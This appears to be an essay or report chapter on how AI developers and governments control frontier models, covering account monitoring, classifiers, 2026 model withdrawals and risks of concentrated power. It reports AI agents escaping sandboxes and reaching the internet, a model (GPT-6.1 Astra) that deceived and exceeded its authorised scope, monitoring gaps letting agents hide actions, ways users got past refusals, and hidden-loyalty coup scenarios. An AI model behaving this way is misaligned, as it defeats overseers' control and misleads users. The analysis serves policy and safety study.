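A developer's monitoring begins with user accounts. Anthropic does not serve users in China, Russia or Iran, and it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of a forbidden location or of resale. People get round this with rented American servers, throwaway email addresses and resellers who run thousands of accounts. They also steal API keys, the secret strings that identify a paying customer's software. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended with the rightful owners' traffic.

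Developers have much firmer control over models they have not released. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to access a pre-release Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.

The next check is the model itself, which may refuse a request. In a case involving Iranian spyware, Anthropic found that Claude had refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently once the user had split the work into small pieces and spread them over later, shorter sessions. A fake Windows password box looks like ordinary web design if nobody mentions its purpose. A buyer for the Russian defence industry used Claude to write routine price enquiries and tender documents. In a network of more than 20 dating apps, Claude played about 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real people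 in two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those of any role-playing service, and the fraud could not be detected from a single conversation.

Developers therefore add filters, usually classifiers, which are separate models that read the traffic and block particular subjects. These can work very well on the subjects their developers planned for. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It also left a researcher who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals with only Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged had given mostly clerical help.

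But the classifier let through a grant application that Claude drafted in about an hour, on how smallpox's relatives disable the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Anthropic concluded that when a classifier can't tell what a user intends, it cannot both allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones.

A stricter filter would have stopped that application, but it would also have blocked a lot of legitimate medical work. False alarms can far outnumber real ones because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one innocent request in 1,000. Out of ten million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 malicious ones and flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. The developer must then either block everyone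 flagged or pay someone to review the requests.

Human reviewers can find patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its leads come from detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The blocked chikungunya application led investigators to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell.

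Users lose privacy when developers review their conversations. The platform had hidden much of its traffic by using a service with zero data retention, meaning that conversations are not stored. Businesses with confidential data have good reasons to want such arrangements, but Anthropic now thinks that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention. Anthropic's own disclosures show how much a developer can read. It accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. In the forwarded traffic, Anthropic found a user, probably linked to the Chinese army, who believed they were using Moonshot's model Kimi to analyse camera footage of one person's movements.

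The reviewers ban accounts when they find misuse, but the operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days. Banned users also keep what they have already made. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but the group had already built a simulator that runs offline. A consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so it remained in place after the ban ended the design work.

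The last step is to report the case to governments and other companies, because one developer often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. An earlier report with the same title (2025) described a banned influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Three or four companies can share information about such a case fairly easily, although Ball warns that direct exchanges between competitors may break antitrust law and suggests an intermediary. If the attacker runs a model on their own hardware, no developer has records of that use to share.

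### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives the broadest figures on hacking, covering 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 accounts (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Users of only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

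Part of that rise may come from how Anthropic chose the cases, since it analysed only banned accounts it had enough detail about. The study also found that an attacker's behaviour is becoming a poor guide to skill. Because the model supplies the techniques, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct ones on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. This makes it harder for reviewers to decide which alarms to investigate first.

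The largest figures for distillation come from Anthropic's later disclosure. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. Anthropic also attributes another 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot.

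These cases show that a hosted service leaves records that investigators can use, some of them very revealing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which no police force could easily have obtained. But detection often came late. Someone collecting Claude's answers to train a model has most of the data they wanted well before the 151 millionth exchange.

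Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, apart from one distillation case. It attributes this to their safeguards, which is plausible, though Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it gains commercially if readers see it as vigilant and its Chinese competitors as thieves. A list of banned accounts also doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

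### Willingness to act

Developers have shown that they will ban accounts. OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. But a company that bans an account loses only one customer, who may well have been paying with a stolen card. It gives up far more by holding back or withdrawing an entire model, and several developers had to decide whether to do so in 2026.

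Where developers are unwilling, governments can try to change their incentives. Kraakman's method penalises a gatekeeper that fails. Ball proposes nearly the reverse, protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they volunteer for oversight by a private body that the government authorises and supervises. Ritchie and colleagues would have a regulator require developers to keep their models safe, secure them against theft and be open about them. They admit that a country the size of the United Kingdom has limited leverage, because a company that dislikes the rules may leave the market. The United States has more leverage over the companies based there.

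### Where refused users go

In the cases that Anthropic describes, determined people who met a refusal usually looked for another model. The developer of the chikungunya platform built a fallback that sent refused questions to a competitor. Before each new version went live, an automatic test sent in forbidden prompts, and the version failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. (Claude wrote much of this code, having been told that it was a remedy for excessive refusals.)

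Z.ai behaved similarly. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Closing every downloadable model would not have prevented either switch, because Opus 4.6 and its American rival are both closed. A user whose request is refused needs to find only one lenient supplier, so protection is roughly as strong as the weakest safeguards on any sufficiently capable model, including a developer's own older models. This supports having few suppliers, but also requiring them to meet a common standard.

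How good a substitute has to be depends on the task. Almost any recent model can write a convincing phishing email, so a developer achieves little by refusing to. But the bird-flu researcher lost something by switching to weaker models, because experimental design is hard. The premise about substitutes is therefore most plausible for the few tasks that only the newest models can do, and it stops being true for each task once an open model can do it well enough.

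### Why numbers matter for a slowdown

Monitoring deals with individual users, but sometimes a model itself is too dangerous to release. Every developer with such a model must then withhold it. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will release it, even if all of them mean well.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a general account of this problem. Several parties can each take some step that would affect everyone. Each estimates its value to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When the step is in fact harmful, the most optimistic party decides the outcome, and with more parties the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth. If each wrongly decides to act with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least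 one of *N* parties acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model. With three developers, the chance that at least one releases it is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). With ten it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the harm is as large as the typical error in estimating it. Each party then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit, and with four parties, the chance that at least one mistakenly releases the model is about 50%.

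The unilateralist's curse also affects agreements to slow down. If a pause works only when every developer joins, any one of them can block it by refusing. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the pause fails 27% of the time with three developers and 88% of the time with twenty.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently. In fact, developers hire one another's staff, run similar safety tests and watch what their rivals release. If ten developers always followed a single shared judgement, the chance of a release would be 10%, the same as for one developer. If they followed a shared judgement half the time and decided independently otherwise, it would be about 38%. But when the shared judgement is wrong, perhaps because everyone relies on the same faulty test, all ten release the model. Competition may also raise each developer's 10%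 chance, since a company that fears losing customers has a reason to be optimistic about its own model.

A regulator reduces the number of independent decisions more dependably than imitation does. If one regulator binds seven of ten developers and is itself wrong 10% of the time, the regulator and the three unbound developers make four independent decisions, and the chance of a dangerous release falls from 65% to 34%. If the regulator binds only three of the ten, the chance falls to 57%. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws can shift the unilateralist's curse from developers to countries, because the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to permit it. American and Chinese developers answer to different governments, so at least two independent decisions remain until those governments agree.

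Having few developers makes it easier to slow development but isn't strictly necessary. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. They shared a profession, though, and could expect to resume work under rules they had helped to write. Competing companies with investors to satisfy may find it harder to agree to a pause.

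Bostrom and colleagues concede that many things people now regard as progress began with somebody who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as the main lesson. Bostrom and colleagues respond to such historical examples by arguing that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra unilateralism did them good.

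The objection has some force against a general rule of deferring to others, but less against caution over dangerous models, because the calculation concerns a model whose release would do net harm. Developers and regulators will also sometimes misjudge a harmless model as dangerous, and each additional party with a veto makes it more likely that such a model is blocked. If three authorities each have a veto, and each independently makes the mistake of objecting to a beneficial model 10% of the time, they will block about 27% of beneficial models.

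Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action cannot be undone. This makes released weights a particularly bad case, because nobody can recall them. A developer that misjudges a closed model can still withdraw it.

### How few companies a regulator must inspect

A slowdown requires someone to check that developers comply. Ball thinks this is feasible for frontier AI because few firms build it, which makes the work "relatively legible to the law" without a great expansion of government. Ritchie and colleagues quote the British Labour Party's promise of binding rules for "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. They want such rules to complement regulation of how people use AI, because developers understand their systems better than users do and can fix them in more ways, such as by changing the training data.

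Large training runs are also hard to hide. Caputo explains that they need scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which governments can track. The European Union's AI Act accordingly presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

That threshold already misses models close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 but reached only a little over half the threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. The European Commission can still designate such a model based on its abilities, but it first has to know which developers to look at. Caputo suspects that regulators have been relying on a general sense of which developers matter, which works while there are only a few leading companies.

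Ball would regulate companies instead of models. He argues that any fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer at the frontier, and with them small firms that may be unable to comply. A rule for companies could also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which no customer would report. It would not help inspectors much with a model whose weights are public because, as Ball acknowledges, the developer often cannot monitor its use.

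## What happened when frontier models were held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai each temporarily kept a model from the public, and the US government had two others taken offline. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether gatekeepers will withhold a whole model even when doing so hurts them. They differ in who could stop the model, how quickly it was stopped, how long it stayed unavailable and what people could use instead.

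### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but declined to sell it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only a consortium of technology companies could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic withheld the model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners were to use it to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

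*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a document setting out a model's abilities and test results) for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Competitors therefore learned that such abilities were possible, but they could not distil the model (train their own models on its outputs).

Anthropic easily held this model back because no customer had it yet, and it didn't need a government order or an agreement with its rivals. It first gave access to about 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Many of them supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, and each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

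The public waited about two months for a version of the model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release of such abilities. Anthropic doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready when it wrote that. But people relying on its public statements would not have expected a release so soon.

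Anthropic has held back the less restricted version for much longer. Its announcements on the page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that it released Mythos 5.1, like Mythos 5, only to vetted organisations.

People without access to Mythos Preview could still use other strong models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the other model behind the jumps in hacking ability that AISI recorded in April, was publicly available by June. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

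### The order of 12 June

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, requiring the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

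Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. By 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported the shutdown.

#### The government's reasons

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials told Anthropic verbally that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a broader worry in the administration that military or intelligence agencies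 in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, the seven hours cover only the last step of a longer process.

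#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave nobody a new capability. When it later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic also argued that the Amazon technique got into the safety margin around its filters but did not reach the abilities its safeguards were meant to protect. The margin consists of requests that are probably harmless but are blocked as a precaution, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would be far more serious because it would unlock a wide range of harmful help.

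Anthropic suspects that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute. Members of Congress have since proposed giving the government this power.

The comparison with other models is good evidence on the particular flaws in Amazon's report, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The tests can't rule out that a more determined user could have taken the same technique further, or that officials knew something they didn't share. The government has not published its order or its reasons, so outsiders can't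 settle the question.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. In April it had called Mythos too dangerous to release, and in June it sold the same underlying model with added filters. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that if Mythos is such a big risk then Fable may be too, since no model has ever avoided being jailbroken. He thought it equally possible that Anthropic was wrong about the dangers of Mythos and that the government had overreacted to them. These are reasons to doubt Anthropic's judgement, but they don't make the Amazon findings any more dangerous.

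#### The legal questions

The Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that the department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters named specific buyers, but this order covered every foreigner, which Just Security calls unprecedented. Ordinary use by foreigners, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable for spreadsheets, does not seem to fit the Act's description.

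The government also did not explain why it had picked one company. It had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the winter, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, the advocate of private oversight bodies who had briefly served in the administration, as saying he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme hawkishness about national security.

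The order was especially blunt because it used nationality as the test. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included people working on the safeguards in question. Albergotti pointed out that applying the same rule to every developer would make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many of the people who build them are foreign. That would have produced the pause in AI development that some safety advocates had long wanted, but Commerce did not extend the rule to other companies.

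In its client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests that developers and their customers consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep its American customers online, but it would have had to collect proof of nationality from everyone.

#### What users could turn to

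Most people who lost Fable could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download. It performed about as well as closed models from February on AISI's short hacking tasks, so it was no replacement for Mythos 5, but the US government could not order it switched off.

The government handled OpenAI differently. On 2 June it had set up a voluntary framework for developers to offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Later that month, Sobhan reports, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Because the request came before the general release, no ordinary customer lost a model they were already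 using.

#### The return of the models

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies, while Sobhan describes a small group of cybersecurity firms. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so legitimate users face lasting disruption to close a gap that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing new. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic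 broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. Their proposal scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A shared scale might have made June's dispute easier to resolve if the government had agreed to use it.

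### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

The June order concerned the use of finished models. In August and September OpenAI also stopped some training, mainly because of what its own models had done. During a test in July, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", a hacking threshold in its safety rules.

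OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor more of them. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The extra monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

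The pause was limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work but that neither it nor Anthropic was stopping. Customers still got new models. By late September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models, Sol and Luna, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the August measures were insufficient. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security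 overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, once the company had closed the gap and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences.

OpenAI was slow to stop a training run. Its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Under rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* put the delay between a halt order and the end of a job's output at no more than 35 seconds, which would be a large improvement but still requires someone to give the order.

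Outsiders can check only part of this. BNN Bloomberg reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its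 authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had expected the model to work much better without human help, which is when a false report about finished work does the most damage.

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Substitutes can undermine a developer's refusal to help an attacker, because the attacker can use another model to do the same harm. They did not undermine the decision on GPT-6.1, because a business that switches from a deceptive model to a more honest one avoids the harm. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of risk on its own, provided its competitors' models aren't worse.

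### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai also began with a restricted release. It first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and published the weights about two weeks later, in August 2026. (Accounts differ on the exact day.)

By Z.ai's own figures, this model was about level with Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but much weaker at turning them into attacks. Anthropic had predicted that others would need six to twelve months to produce models of the Mythos class. About two months later, a downloadable model had matched one part of that ability, although it still trailed by six to seven months on Epoch AI's broader hacking index.

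During the two weeks, Z.ai had the same control as Anthropic. It could have extended the delay, changed the model or cancelled the release, and the Chinese government could presumably have told it to do any of these. Z.ai lost that control when it published the model. If a serious problem had come to light three days later, as the US government thought had happened with Fable, nobody could have recalled the copies on private servers.

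The two-week delay probably hindered attackers little, because they could already download GLM-5.2 or use a closed model if they were willing to risk a ban. The delay was also slightly shorter than Fable's absence in June.

### How the cases compare

The table lists GPT-5.6 separately because OpenAI limited it at the government's request, and treats OpenAI's training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra as separate decisions.

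| What was held back | Who could stop it | How fast | How long | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Before any public release | About two months until Fable 5; later Mythos models also restricted | Older Claude models; GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, through Anthropic | About seven hours after the order | 19 days for Fable; 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.5; GLM-5.2 |
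| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Before general release | Still limited on 1 July | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI's training runs | OpenAI | Nearly three hours for the run of 20 September | Two weeks in the summer; up to 11 days in September | OpenAI's released models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Before release | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
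| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, until it published the weights | Before publication | About two weeks | GLM-5.2; closed models |

The June order is the strongest evidence for the claim that a few developers are easier to control. The government sent one letter to one company, and users all over the world lost access to Fable on a Friday night. Fable was also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but those are large American companies too. The government could have withdrawn every closed model at that level with only a few more letters. It has no comparable way to withdraw GLM-5.2, even though that was the weaker model.

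The same order was poorly suited to its apparent purpose. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. The order would have made more sense as a precaution against access to the stronger abilities that Fable's filters block, since weaker models could not provide them. But nobody has published evidence that a user had reached those abilities.

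Every hold ended within about two months except those on GPT-6.1 Astra and the restricted Mythos line, and possibly the one on GPT-5.6, which had no published end date by 1 July. Open-weight models take longer than two months to catch up at hacking, so they are unlikely to be why most of these holds ended. Commerce lifted its order after Anthropic changed a filter and made some promises, and OpenAI resumed training when it was satisfied with its own repairs. A developer with a lead of several months can therefore pause for a few weeks without losing its lead, but this is weak evidence of whether it would accept a pause of a year.

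None of the cases shows whether holding a model back prevented an attack. To establish that, an investigator would have to find someone who wanted to use the model for an attack, couldn't, and didn't carry out the attack with another model. Anthropic found almost no misuse of Fable or Mythos, which could mean that its safeguards worked, that attackers went elsewhere, or that Anthropic missed them.

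The harm from the shutdown is just as hard to measure. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it to defend their software. They may still have had Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. When Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still negotiating access for the other partners, including those abroad.

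## The dangers of leaving control with a few companies

People who lost Claude Fable 5 on a Friday night in June 2026 had no say in the decision and never got a published reason. Critics of concentrated control think anyone who depends on a closed model is always in this position. They raise four objections. A company, or a government acting through it, may abuse its power. One theft or one faulty safeguard may affect everybody at once. The companies that advise on safety rules may profit from them. The companies may also cause accidents with the models they are guarding.

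### Abuse of power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues against an early proposal to license the development of powerful models. Howard compares such a model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A developer that has to guarantee safety must therefore keep the model to itself and offer the public only a narrow service. People inside the company can still use the full model without filters, fine-tune it, study its internal workings and build its successor faster than outsiders could. Howard argues that licensing is unnecessary if AI never becomes enormously powerful, and that if it does, licensing creates a power gap between insiders and everyone else that no society could sustain.

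This leaves out a large middle ground. A model can be good enough at hacking to justify some restrictions without making its owner more powerful than a state, and the models of 2026 seem to be like this. But Howard was right that there would be two tiers, such as Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

Anthropic used its position against possible rivals when it released Fable on 9 June. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic disclosed that it would make Fable less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips and building software for very large training runs. Without telling users, Anthropic would alter their prompts, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known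 whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had interfered.

Dean Ball called the covert approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic gave way within two days, as Goldman (2026) and others reported. In a statement Willison quotes, it apologised and explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

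Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, uses this episode to argue that AI is becoming a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. He writes that Anthropic reversed course, but by Anthropic's own account it gave up only the secrecy and kept the restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, explains that Fable's apps now pass such requests to a weaker Opus model and notify the user, while programmers who use the API get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic says it is worried about speeding up other developers whose systems would be as risky as its own but less well protected.

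This correction doesn't affect Konwinski's main objection, which is that Anthropic's leaders assumed the decision was theirs to make. He doesn't think they are malicious, or even that the decision was necessarily a bad one. But under the safety case for gatekeeping, a company that believes its competitors are careless has a reason to hinder them. It also has a profit motive to do so, and outsiders can't tell which one moved it. Public criticism did work quickly here, but only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, deep in a 319-page document.

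*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how people could seize a country by controlling AI that is much stronger than today's and surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. Even a small coup, such as the one in 1967 in which 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), needs other soldiers to stand aside. A dictator also needs officials and workers to keep doing their jobs. The ability of these soldiers, officials and workers to refuse is one of the main checks on power.

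Soldiers and officials can check a head of state's power, but AI could remove that check if the head of state replaced them with systems that obeyed no one else. A company executive could act less visibly by having AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them was running military drones. Exclusive access to the best models makes both plans easier, because outsiders would lack the skill to detect the hidden loyalty and the means to match the plotters' planning and hacking.

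Even a short lead might give a company a large advantage. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2. Open-weight models are at least four months behind the best closed models today.

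Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the case for this danger rests mostly on arguments about how one could happen. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because too many people would be involved. Developers still employ those people, and in June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. The protection they provide will weaken as models take over more of the research.

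Governments can use a company's control without a coup, as the June order showed. A company can also resist a government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance. Such a refusal might be easier to overcome if the government had only one supplier to pressure.

Mark Zuckerberg's remedy, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is to give everyone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. The example is persuasive partly because a court has a judge and rules that both sides must follow, while an attack on a power grid has neither. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies that Zuckerberg offers a false choice, because elected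 governments can regulate access without handing all power to one or two companies. Zuckerberg also has a stake in the answer, since Meta has struggled to keep up with its closed rivals (Fortune, 2026) and would gain if their exclusive models lost value.

Davidson and colleagues favour less open access than Zuckerberg does. They would share strategic abilities widely, give hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons design abilities. Their argument supports having several holders of advanced AI who can watch one another, a much weaker conclusion than that everyone should be able to download the weights.

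### Theft and shared failures

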